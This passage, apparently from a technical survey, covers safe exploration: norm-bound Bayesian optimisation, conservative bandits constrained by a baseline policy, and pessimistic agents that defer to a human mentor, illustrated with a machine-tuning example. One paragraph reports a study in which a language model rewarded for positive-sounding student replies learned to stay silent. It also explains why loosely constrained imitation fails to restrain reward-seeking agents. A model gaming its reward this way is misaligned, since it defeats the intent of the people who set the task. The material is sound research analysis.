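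These results provide little evidence about what happens when the slope bound is wrong, because the researchers calculated the steepest slope from each test function and added 10%. A workshop can't do this with an unknown machine. Estimating the slope from trials doesn't solve the problem, because the trials can miss a steep dip between them, and the trials used for the estimate must themselves be safe. The advantage of a slope bound is that engineers can interpret it. They may know from physics or experience how fast vibration can change with speed.

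LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a speed close to the best one it can reach safely. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores poorly in some unusual cases, although they saw none in their experiments. False alarms are another practical problem. At a speed with a true margin of 0.5, an error of 1 unit can produce a reading of −0.5, and the operator may stop the machine even though the speed is safe. In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the largest error to prevent this, which also made the safe set smaller.

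### Estimating the norm from random functions

A safe agent that estimates the norm should start with a bound that is probably too high and lower it as data come in. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) presents such a method. A neural network first predicts the norm from the trials so far. The algorithm then generates thousands of random functions that fit the data and checks whether the prediction exceeds their average norm by a statistical margin. If it doesn't, the algorithm generates more functions and may raise the prediction. For a test function with a norm of 1, the check required a bound of 5.71 after 5 trials, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

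PACSBO's guarantee covers only the norm estimate, and it assumes that the true norm is no higher than the average norm of the random functions. In 2025, Tokmak and colleagues added a safety theorem and a tighter estimate. After each trial, the newer algorithm updates its bound as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random functions, each a sum of about 500 bumps shaped like the kernel. The bumps at tested settings get whatever heights make the function fit the measurements, allowing for noise. The rest get random positions and random heights between −1 and 1.
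2. Calculate the norm of each function and discard the highest few. With the settings in the experiments, the algorithm can discard nearly 80.
3. Take the highest remaining norm as the new bound, unless a neural network predicts a higher one.
4. If the bound from the previous trial was lower, keep that one instead.

The agent then chooses its next trial much as SafeOpt does. According to the theorem, every trial in the run is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), where γ and δ are the permitted chances that the norm bound is too low and that noise misleads the agent. The experiments used γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, which gives 89%. There is also a 1% chance that the sample of random functions is too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold. An 11% risk of an unsafe trial is high for a machine that one mistake can wreck. The designer can choose a smaller γ, but this raises the norm bound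 and slows exploration.

Step 4 weakens the guarantee further. Each trial's bound has up to a 10% chance of being too low, and the lowest of 20 such bounds can be too low more often than any one of them. The proof uses the single-trial 10% for the whole run and doesn't add up these chances. Once the bound is too low, it also never rises again.

### Whether the true function resembles the random ones

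The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the function. They argue that SafeOpt's fixed bound is also a prior restriction, and that their assumption at least lets the data change the bound.

The designer still determines much of the estimate in advance by choosing the number of bumps and their maximum height. A sum of 500 bumps with heights between −1 and 1 can have a norm of up to 500, but only if all the bumps coincide. Before any trials, the average squared norm is 500/3, so a typical norm is about 13, and a norm of 100 practically never occurs. PACSBO's example used 100 bumps, for which a typical norm is about 5.8, almost the same as the bound of 5.71 it required after five trials. At that stage, the bound therefore reflected the designer's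 settings much more than the data.

In a test of the 2025 method on 200 random functions, the bound was too low for only two, well within the permitted 10%. But the test was easy, because the functions were sums of random bumps, like the method's own random functions. Their norms were also between 1 and 10, below the typical norm of 13 that the method starts from. None of them had a hidden dip that the method's random functions would rarely reproduce.

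One of PACSBO's simulations broke the assumption. The true norm was 2, but the random functions were built from bumps no higher than 0.04, so their typical norm was only about 0.2. SafeOpt with an assumed norm of 0.4 ran unsafe trials, while PACSBO stayed safe. The neural network's prediction probably kept it safe, since the check against random functions required only a small norm. That is encouraging, but nothing guarantees that the network will be right about a new machine.

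Even when the assumption holds, this is a weaker kind of guarantee than SafeOpt's, which covers every function within the norm bound. A guarantee based on random functions holds only on average over the functions the designer considers likely, so the risk for a particular machine can be much higher.

### Local norms

A single norm for the whole dial can make the agent too cautious where the function changes slowly. If vibration rises sharply near a resonance at 1,300 rpm, the norm is large, and SafeOpt with a correct bound has wide intervals even around 1,000 rpm. Tokmak and colleagues expect this to be common, because systems often change abruptly where they become unstable. They give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a in each step. It returns to equilibrium if a is 0.9999 but moves further and further away if a is 1.0001.

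PACSBO therefore estimates separate norms for the region spanned by its trials, a slightly larger region and the whole range. The 2025 algorithm instead draws several cubes of increasing size around each tested setting and estimates a norm for each cube. It finds the useful trial in each cube whose outcome is most uncertain, then runs the most uncertain of these. Around 1,000 rpm, a low local norm lets the agent take larger steps than the global norm would allow.

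The safety theorem then requires the assumption about random functions to hold within every cube. This is a strong condition because a cube can extend beyond the tested settings. If a cube extends from calm speeds into the start of the resonance, trials at the calm speeds may not reveal the change.

### Simulations and a real pendulum

In a simulation with one parameter and a true norm of 5, the 2025 algorithm found the best setting without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt with an assumed norm of 25 explored too slowly to find it, and with an assumed norm of 1 it made unsafe trials.

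Tokmak and colleagues then tested both algorithms on six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a four-legged robot walk. For each task, they trained a controller, changed the environment (for example, by adding wind) and let the algorithms tune a constant correction to the controller's actions. The 2025 algorithm improved the reward on all six tasks without breaking the safety constraint. SafeOpt often broke the constraint when the assumed norm was low, for example by crashing the spacecraft, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when the norm was high.

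Better norm estimates don't explain all of this advantage. On the two tasks with the most parameters, which had six and eight, SafeOpt barely explored even with a low norm, because its grid of possible settings was too coarse. The newer algorithm uses a separate, finer grid in each cube, which would help even if the designer knew the norm.

Both newer algorithms have also tuned two controller settings on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright by rotating the arm it is attached to. PACSBO had no failures in 15 trials, and the 2025 algorithm had none in 30 and improved the controller considerably. Neither experiment included SafeOpt with a guessed norm, so the comparison between the methods comes only from the simulations. A few dozen trials on one device also can't confirm a low failure rate.

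### Extrapolating the norm from finer grids

If the operator can measure the function anywhere without risk or noise, much better estimates are possible. Wenzel and colleagues fit the simplest function to data on a series of finer and finer grids. Its norm rises towards the true norm as the grid spacing h shrinks. If the true function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the squared norm approaches its limit approximately as

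c − c′·h^β,

where β is a positive exponent here, not SafeOpt's multiplier. The method fits c, c′ and β to the results and takes √c as the estimate. A second version estimates an upper bound by adding up the increases that still finer grids would bring.

For a sine wave with a true norm of 21.192, the estimate was 21.190 and the upper bound 21.288. In the 16 cases where the true norm was known, the upper bound was at least that high in 15 and fell short by less than 0.002% in the other. These tests used up to 513 points for functions of one variable. The theory describes the limit of an infinitely fine grid, so Wenzel and colleagues say that applying it to a finite grid is partly a heuristic. The estimate can still miss a dip narrower than the grid spacing.

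The method can't help an operator whose trials might break the spindle, but it suits functions that a computer can evaluate safely. Wenzel and colleagues applied it to a chemical reactor's controller, which does a long calculation at each step that engineers would like to replace with a quick approximation. They estimated a norm of about 46 and used it to bound the error of an approximation built from 50 points. The bound held at all 10,000 points on a grid.

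### Sampling whole functions

A different approach avoids the norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) generates random functions that fit the data and uses their lowest and highest values at each setting as the ends of the interval. In an example with 1,000 settings and a 10% allowed chance that the true function would leave the interval anywhere, the standard theory required 21,338 random functions. Only a few of these determine the ends of the interval, and a method that takes this into account needed 674 in its final round and 1,877 in total.

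The random functions can include sudden jumps, which most kernels used with SafeOpt can't represent. A workshop that expects vibration to jump at certain speeds can include those jumps in the model. But the true function must again come from the same distribution as the random ones, and Tokmak and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong model to future work. Their safety theorem also covers each trial separately, so with a permitted risk of 10% per trial, it gives no useful guarantee for a run of 20. When the algorithm was tested on the Furuta pendulum, none of the 20 trials was unsafe.

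### Assuming a bound on a simulator's error

Reinforcement learning also requires some such assumption. Vignola and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", because no one can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the environment behaves. Their guarantee assumes a known norm bound, but only on the difference between the true system and a model the designer already has, such as a simulator. If a simulator already reproduces the spindle's resonance, the remaining error may be simple even though the vibration is complex.

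The designer still has to know how wrong the simulator might be. Vignola and colleagues also assume that at least one policy is safe for every system that the initial bound allows. If the designer overestimates the simulator's error, there may be no such policy, in which case the agent can't start.

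## Exploration limited by a baseline policy

SafeOpt and its successors check the safety of every action before trying it. A workshop can use a looser rule if bad settings only waste parts. Its manager knows that the old speed works well enough, and lets the agent try poor speeds while searching for a better one, as long as its total earnings at every point in the run are at least 90% of what the old speed would have earned by then. The old speed is the baseline policy, a way of acting already known to be acceptable.

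### How the agent builds and spends a budget

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, first studied this rule. If the baseline averages μ₀ per round and the permitted loss is a fraction α, the agent must satisfy

μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t

after every round t, where μ(a) is again the average reward of action a. The budget is the left side minus the right, so each round of the baseline adds αμ₀ to it. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats these steps:

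1. Find the action that ordinary UCB would take next.
2. Estimate what the budget would be after that action, using the bottom of every action's confidence interval, or zero if the interval extends below zero.
3. If this pessimistic estimate is at least zero, take the action.
4. Otherwise, play the baseline, which builds up the budget for later exploration.

Suppose the old speed averages 0.5 and α is 0.1. The workshop must average at least 0.45 per part, so each part cut at the old speed adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried speed might score 0, so one trial can use up 0.45. The operator therefore cuts nine parts at the old speed before the first trial.

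Now suppose the new speed really averages 0.6. In a run of a million parts, with confidence intervals of the usual width √(2 log T / n), the operator can guarantee an average of only about 0.07 after 100 trials. Those trials earned about 60 points, but the operator can count only about 7 toward the 45 that the constraint requires. Covering the difference takes about 750 parts at the old speed. The apparent shortfall peaks at 46 points after about 300 trials and disappears after about 1,230. In all, the operator needs about 920 parts at the old speed to stay within the constraint while testing a speed that was better from the start.

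### What the constraint costs

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order √(KT) + K/(αμ₀), where K is the number of other speeds. With 99 other speeds and a million parts, the first term is about 10,000 and the second about 2,000. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even one that has to meet the constraint only at the end of the run.

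This penalty is small compared with those in the earlier examples of favouring one speed, because the manager now allows a much larger loss. Ten per cent of the old speed's earnings over a million parts is 50,000 points. For that allowance, Lattimore's inequality gives a minimum regret of about 99 × 1,000,000/50,000, or 2,000, against some other speed. His unbalanced MOSS can also keep the total loss over the run within this allowance, but it explores too much early on and can break the constraint at that stage.

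Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large a budget the agent needs. Suppose there are 100 speeds, the best averages 0.6, and an exploring algorithm has regret of at most 10√t after t exploratory parts. The best speed exceeds the required average by 0.15, so the algorithm's total falls short of the requirement by at most

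10√t − 0.15t.

This peaks at about 170 points after 1,100 exploratory parts, then falls because the algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the allowance. The operator can save 170 points by cutting 3,300 parts at the old speed, but each of those parts loses 0.1 points compared with the best speed, or 330 points in total.

In general, this extra regret is of order

KΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is the gap between the best action and the baseline. Yang and colleagues show that this is the lowest possible, up to logarithmic factors. A naive alternative, BudgetFirst, starts by saving enough to cover the most that its learning algorithm could lose in the whole run. The two compare as follows over a million parts:

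| Permitted loss | Parts at the old speed | Points lost on those parts | Parts at the old speed with BudgetFirst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,300 | 330 | 200,000 |
| 1% | 48,000 | 4,800 | All |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 50,000 | All |

If the gap stays the same, lowering the baseline reward has the same effect as lowering α, because only their product matters. The constraint reduces the agent's reward only slightly when the baseline is nearly optimal, because the agent loses little each time it plays the baseline.

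### Where assumed complexity enters

The agent can spend only what its confidence intervals guarantee, and their width depends on how complex the designer assumes the problem to be. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the method to rewards that are weighted sums of d features. Their algorithm, CLUCB, explores only if it would meet the constraint under the worst weights in its confidence set. The radius of that set is

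σ·√(d·log((1 + (m + 1)D²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·B,

where σ is the size of the noise, m the number of exploratory rounds so far, D a limit on the size of the features, λ a constant used in fitting the weights, and δ the permitted probability of failure. B is an assumed limit on the length of the weight vector, much like SafeOpt's norm bound.

The proved limit on the number of baseline rounds grows as d²(√λ·B + σ)², ignoring logarithms. Assuming d = 400 features instead of 4 multiplies the limit by 10,000. Raising B from 1 to 10, with λ and σ both equal to 1, multiplies it by about 30. Overestimating complexity only delays exploration, because every baseline round adds to the budget, whereas with SafeOpt an overestimate can end exploration.

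If the designer underestimates complexity, the true weights may lie outside the confidence set, and the agent can break the constraint without detecting it. Suppose a missing feature makes the agent calculate that certain settings average at least 0.46 when they really average 0.40. For each part made with those settings, the agent records a gain of 0.01, while the true budget falls by 0.05. After 1,000 such parts, the agent has recorded a gain of 10 points, but the true budget has fallen by 50. More data may correct the estimate, but only after the agent has broken the constraint.

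Kazerouni and colleagues tested CLUCB on 1,000 random problems with 100 actions and four features. It never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, while ordinary linear UCB broke it in a significant share of them, especially when α was small. Rewards in these tests were weighted sums of the four features, as CLUCB assumes, so the results don't show how it performs when that assumption is wrong.

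### Comparison with an oracle

An agent constrained by a baseline policy can lose reward because of the constraint itself and because it doesn't know whether it is meeting the constraint. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) separated these two effects in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* by giving one version of Conservative UCB an oracle that computes the true budget. This version still had to learn which action was best, but its regret was almost the same as that of UCB with no constraint. Ordinary Conservative UCB had much higher regret. In these simulations, nearly all the extra regret came from pessimistic estimates of the budget, and very little came from the constraint itself.

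Conservative UCB is too pessimistic partly because it allows for error in each action's average separately. If the operator tries 99 speeds 400 times each, every average is uncertain by about 0.26, and the separate allowances add up to about 10,400 points. The operator would have to make 208,000 parts at the old speed to cover them. But the errors largely cancel out when the scores are added together, so a single allowance for the sum of all 39,600 scores is only about 1,050 points, which 21,000 parts would cover.

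Garcelon and colleagues use such a combined allowance. They also let the agent choose the most promising action that passes the check, so it doesn't have to return to the baseline whenever UCB's first choice fails. They tested both changes on problems with ten actions, a permitted loss of 5% and a million rounds. The combined allowance alone reduced regret by 43%, the new choice rule alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. These figures come from the one problem out of 70 where the full method had the smallest advantage.

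The new choice rule mattered more in a linear problem with 30 actions and 100 features. There it matched the oracle version, which was given the true budget but could still pick only UCB's first choice or the baseline.

In *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, Cheng (2026) finds similar waste when the baseline's reward is also uncertain, because separate bounds on the new action and the baseline can count the same error twice. If the operator is unsure how much hardness lowers the score at either speed, that uncertainty partly cancels out when the speeds are compared. In Cheng's experiments, bounding the difference in reward directly greatly reduced the use of the baseline.

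### Counting rewards instead of estimating them

The combined allowance also makes the constraint less dependent on assumed complexity. The constraint starts from the rewards the agent has received, and the size of the allowance depends on the noise, not on the number of features or the length of the weight vector. Only the estimated reward for the next action still depends on those two quantities. A wrong assumption about them can lead the agent to overestimate that reward, but the agent counts what it actually earned before exploring again. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the noise bound is correct, the agent's total can therefore fall short of the requirement by at most about 1 point.

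Wu and colleagues also give a version that needs no estimates. It assumes that the baseline pays a fixed reward, and it applies the constraint to the rewards the agent actually receives. The agent explores only if its total would still be high enough after a reward of zero. Errors about smoothness, dimension or noise cannot break this constraint, and an adversary may choose the other rewards. The proved bound on the added loss is higher, of order K/(αμ₀)² up to logarithms, or about 40,000 points in the example instead of 2,000. Wu and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

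### Budgets in reinforcement learning

If the baseline's rewards are random, no agent can guarantee that its actual total will keep up with what the baseline would have received. Suppose every part scores 0 or 1, and the best speed averages 0.6 while the old speed, which is the baseline, averages 0.5. Even an agent that uses the best speed from the start has a 20% chance of scoring 0 on the first part when the old speed would have scored 1. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about Markov decision processes, where the transitions between states are random too. Allowing for bad luck would require extra slack that grows with √t.

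They instead compare the expected total reward from the sequence of policies the agent has chosen so far with that from running the baseline throughout.

Returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately. If a fast setting has blunted the cutting tool, the old speed might average only 0.3 until someone replaces the tool. The budget then shrinks by 0.15 per part even though the operator has stopped exploring. The agent must therefore consider both the reward a policy earns and the state it leaves the machine in.

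CUCRL2 adds this check to UCRL2. For each policy, it multiplies a pessimistic estimate of the gain by the number of rounds, then subtracts an estimate of the bias span in case the policy started in a bad state. Regret still grows as √T, but the number of rounds that use the baseline policy can also grow as √T, whereas in bandits it stays constant apart from logarithms.

The bound also depends on the longest expected travel time between two states under any policy, however bad. This can be much larger than the diameter, which is calculated using the fastest policy for each trip. The proof requires it to be finite, so every policy must eventually reach every state. Garcelon and colleagues don't know whether this requirement can be avoided. In a simulated inventory problem, CUCRL2 always met the constraint, while UCRL2 often broke it early in the run.

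CUCRL2 relies on a model with a finite number of states. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) handles continuous problems by estimating a new policy's reward from earlier runs, reweighted according to how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. This method doesn't need the model, but it assumes a limit on how much any policy under consideration can differ from the mix of policies already used.

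### Constraints on each episode

A cumulative budget lets the agent concentrate its losses in one episode. If each episode is the treatment of one patient, an agent that has done well with 100 patients can do badly with the next one and still stay within budget. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) note in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that earlier algorithms do this. Their own method gives each episode a separate budget, and good results later in the episode can't make up for earlier losses.

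With a budget of 1 point per patient, the agent explores until its estimated loss exceeds 0.5, then follows the baseline. If it explored only at the start of each treatment, it would never learn about later stages. The agent therefore records the state in which it stopped exploring and resumes exploring when a later patient reaches that state. This requires that every policy reach every state soon enough and that no single action use more than half the budget.

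*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sets a minimum expected reward for each episode. Its algorithm, StepMix, follows the baseline for the first few steps of an episode and an optimistic policy for the rest. It uses the fewest baseline steps for which a pessimistic estimate of the reward still meets the minimum. The constraint adds a term to the regret that, apart from logarithmic factors, doesn't grow with the number of episodes. This term does grow as 1/κ² when κ, the permitted loss per episode, is small.

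A second algorithm, EpsMix, chooses at random between the two policies at the start of each episode. If the required reward is 9 and the pessimistic estimates are 10 for the baseline and 5 for the optimistic policy, EpsMix uses the optimistic policy with probability 1/5. This meets the requirement on average, but one patient in five gets the policy that might earn only 5.

The strictest version applies the limit to every action, so the agent can't use earlier gains to offset a risky trial. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) uses this version.

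### Losses that a budget permits

A constraint on total reward doesn't forbid individual disastrous actions. If a wrecked spindle counts only as a part that scores 0, it uses 0.45 points of the budget, and nine parts at the old speed make up for it. The manager could instead record it as a loss of 10,000 points. Any untried speed might then lose that much, so the operator would have to cut about 200,000 parts at the old speed before the first trial. Even then, the agent could still wreck the spindle without breaking the constraint.

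If the workshop can't replace the spindle, it can't return to the baseline either, so the budget never recovers. The assumption that every policy can reach every state excludes this case. To prevent such damage, an agent has to check each action separately, as SafeOpt does, or ask a mentor before it acts.

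## Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

Suppose any new speed might permanently wreck the spindle, and nobody knows how fast vibration rises with speed or how large the vibration function's RKHS norm is. But an experienced machinist can set up the machine for any part on request. The machinist is a mentor, a trusted person or policy that the agent can ask or defer to. The agent can learn about risky actions from the mentor's choices without trying those actions first. It still has to decide when to ask, which requires some assumption about the environment or the mentor.

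### Planning for the worst of several worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that starts with a list of world-models. Each is a complete account of how observations and rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. One number between 0 and 1, β, sets how pessimistic it is (this is not SafeOpt's multiplier). In each round, the agent does the following:

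1. Rank the world-models by current weight, and take models from the top until their total weight exceeds β.
2. For each policy, calculate its value in each of these models and keep the lowest. The value is an average of future rewards in which later rewards count less. Pick the policy with the highest worst-case value.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current weights, and calculate how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the worst-case value from step 2 by more than a random positive amount, let the mentor act. Do the same if the worst-case value is 0.
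4. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

Suppose the old speed scores 0.5 on every part, and the agent has three models of what a new speed would do:

- **Better** (weight 0.90). The new speed scores 0.8.
- **Worse** (weight 0.07). The new speed scores 0.4.
- **Fatal** (weight 0.03). The new speed wrecks the spindle, and that part and all later ones score 0.

Suppose also that a measurement at the old speed later rules out Worse, which raises the weight of Better to 0.968 and that of Fatal to 0.032. The agent's choices depend on β:

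| β | Models in the set at first | Worst case at the new speed | First choice | Choice after the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Better | 0.8 | New speed | New speed |
| 0.95 | Better, Worse | 0.4 | Old speed | New speed |
| 0.99 | Better, Worse, Fatal | 0 | Old speed | Old speed |

With β at 0.95, Fatal is not in the set, so the agent avoids the new speed at first only because it might score 0.4. Once the measurement rules out Worse, Better's probability alone exceeds 0.95, and the agent switches to the new speed even though Fatal has become slightly more likely. With β at 0.99, Fatal stays in the set.

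The more cautious agents can still learn about the new speed from the machinist. Suppose they give a 10% chance that the machinist always uses the new speed and a 90% chance that the machinist always uses the old one. Before the measurement, 9% of an agent's draws combine Better with a machinist who uses the new speed. In those draws, deferring would score 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the random amount in step 3 is uniform between 0 and 2, it falls below this difference of 0.3 15% of the time. The agent therefore defers on about 1.35% of parts, or once in 74. If the machinist then uses the new speed and scores 0.8, the agent rules out Worse and Fatal and adopts the new speed. If the machinist uses the old speed, the agent concludes that the machinist always does, and stops asking. An agent with β at 0.99 then stays at the old speed forever. It does as well as the machinist, but if Better is true,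 it scores 0.3 points less on every part than it would at the new speed.

### What the two guarantees require

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the value of the agent's policy at least approaches that of the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as a wrecked spindle. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

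(1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world-model. The product c·w is the prior weight of a pessimistic twin of the true model, which makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. No data can count against the twin relative to the truth before E happens, so the ratio of their weights, c, stays the same. As long as the twin is in the set, any policy about to cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers another policy or, if every policy has a worst case of 0, defers. Here, being unable to tell two worlds apart helps the agent, because it keeps the worse world under consideration.

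The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it, because the twin is on the list as long as the models can represent the event. This is a great advantage over methods that need a defined safety measure. The designer must still choose β, however. If Better is the true model, Fatal is its twin for the event of running at the new speed. Fatal has a weight of 0.03, so keeping the failure probability to at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.9997. With β at 0.95, the bound on that probability is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

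Prior weight therefore plays the role of the complexity parameter. Cohen and Hutter's main example of a model class is the set of all computable world-models. A common prior for such a class halves a model's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. If the twin's program is 100 bits long, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰, and β must be within about 10⁻³² of 1 for the same guarantee. A designer who underestimates the program's length sets β too low. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone at first, so that the true model has a large weight by the time the agent takes over. This initial period doesn't raise c, which depends on how complicated the event is to describe.

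No value of β helps if the relevant models are missing from the list. If the list contained only Better and Worse, even the most pessimistic agent would switch to the new speed after the measurement. Including every computable model makes such an omission unlikely, but then nobody can carry out the calculations, so the agent is practical only for very simple lists.

Too high a β leads to excessive deference. For example, a model might fit the first 1,000 parts perfectly but predict a score of 0 for every later part, whatever the agent does. If this model is in the set when part 1,001 arrives, every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and the machinist has to cut that part. Similar models exist for part 1,002 and every later one, and a higher β admits more of them. For any β below 1, these forced deferrals eventually stop, provided that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. But Cohen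 and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes, and they note that traps rule out regret bounds in general environments.

The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

### Pessimism about the mentor's policy

An agent that only imitates its mentor doesn't have to model the environment. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the same kind of pessimism to a list of policies the mentor might be following. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in its current set gives it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. If one policy uses the old speed 90% of the time and the new speed 10%, and another uses them 70% and 30%,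 the agent uses the old speed with probability 0.7 and the new one with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.2. If any policy in the set never uses the new speed, the agent uses it only when the mentor chooses it.

A parameter α controls how unlikely a policy can be and still stay in the set. The designer should set it a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the mentor's true policy, which requires estimating that weight. In a toy example, the mentor recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, who leave if the recommendations no longer match their tastes. The agent considered about half a million policies, with α at 10⁻¹⁴. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 rounds, roughly 12,000 of which required a recommendation. No client left in any of 20 runs. The policies considered always included the true one, so the example doesn't show what happens when it is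 missing.

Ordinary Bayesian imitation is less safe as a restraint on an agent that also seeks reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied agents that may depart only a limited amount from an imitation of a trusted policy, a common arrangement in training language models. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitation gives some probability to actions the trusted person would never take, because it can't rule them out. The agent can then take those actions while departing only slightly from the imitation. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

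Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a language model that played a teacher and received reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The model often learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student still earned a neutral score. With the smaller of two allowances, another language model judged the trained model's teaching worse than the original model's in about 85% of comparisons. Pessimistic imitation would solve the problem in theory, because it never overstates how likely the mentor is to take an action, as long as the mentor's true policy stays in its set. But Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute it. They suggest that several models together might approximate it, but are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

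### When an agent has to keep asking

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) takes a non-Bayesian approach. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

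This objective requires the total risk over the run to go to zero, not just the average risk per part. An agent with ordinary regret of √T over a million parts loses 0.001 per part on average. If each loss is a 0.1% chance of wrecking the machine, the machine has a 37% chance of surviving the first 1,000 parts and almost no chance of surviving a million. The agent also learns only what the mentor would do. It never sees the payoffs, because an operator can observe whether the spindle broke but not how likely it was to break.

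To use the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to similar situations. Suppose the machinist chooses between a fast and a slow speed according to each blank's hardness, measured from 0 to 1. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the machinist's choice for a blank of hardness x′ on a blank of hardness x changes the risk by at most L·|x − x′|. They call this assumption local generalization.

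Even so, in the worst case, any algorithm whose rate of asking goes to zero becomes almost certain to cause catastrophe as runs get longer, although the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, the range of hardness might be divided into 10,000 bands, with the right speed in each band independent of the others. The wrong speed is harmless at the edges of a band and has a risk of L/20,000 in the middle. If L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million parts, it learns the right speed in at most 1,000 bands. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it uses the wrong speed on about 450,000 parts, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The machine's chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or roughly 1 in 77,000. Knowing L or the hardness of every blank in advance doesn't help the agent, because the machinist's rule is too complicated to learn from so few answers.

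### The familiarity test

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by VC dimension and Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations to which the policies in a class can assign two actions in every possible combination. It is 1 for rules that use the slow speed above some hardness and the fast speed below it, because no such rule uses the slow speed on a softer blank and the fast speed on a harder one. A finite VC dimension is enough if no narrow range of situations occurs much more often than it would if all situations were equally likely. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best learner.

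Their algorithm combines Hedge, a standard method for learning from full feedback, with a check on whether each situation is familiar:

1. With a fixed probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Look for a recorded situation close to the current one in which the mentor took that same action. If there is one, take the action.
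4. If there isn't, ask the mentor, follow the answer and record it.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity test limits the harm from each. With one feature and a million parts, the algorithm asks the mentor about a random tenth of the parts and treats two blanks as similar if their hardness differs by at most 0.0001. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the dimension of the class, it makes about 100 mistakes. If L is 1, each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of about 1%. The familiarity test adds about 10,000 questions to the 100,000 random ones. As the run gets longer, both the total regret and the share of parts that need the mentor go to zero.

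The agent has to know the policy class but not L. But the regret bound is proportional to L, so the 1% becomes 100% if L is 100, even though the agent behaves the same way in both cases. The agent adapts to L in long enough runs, but a designer who doesn't know L can't say how long is enough. Similarly, a designer who doesn't know the diameter of a Markov decision process can't always tell how good a learned policy is.

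If the mentor's policy is outside the assumed class, the familiarity test can still protect the agent. Suppose the machinist also uses the slow speed on one range of soft blanks, so that no single cut-off can represent the machinist's policy. In that range, the agent keeps proposing the fast speed, finds no nearby blank on which the machinist used it, and asks again. The agent stays safe but never stops needing the machinist there. The test can fail when a mentor's choices alternate over ranges narrower than the similarity threshold, because the agent can then almost always find a nearby blank on which the mentor used the speed that is wrong for the current one.

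Local generalization is still needed when the mentor's policy class is learnable. Without local generalization, a single deviation from the mentor could make catastrophe certain. Plaut and colleagues show that no agent can avoid every deviation while rarely asking for help, even when the policy class has a finite VC dimension and no range of situations is overrepresented.

### Mistakes with lasting consequences

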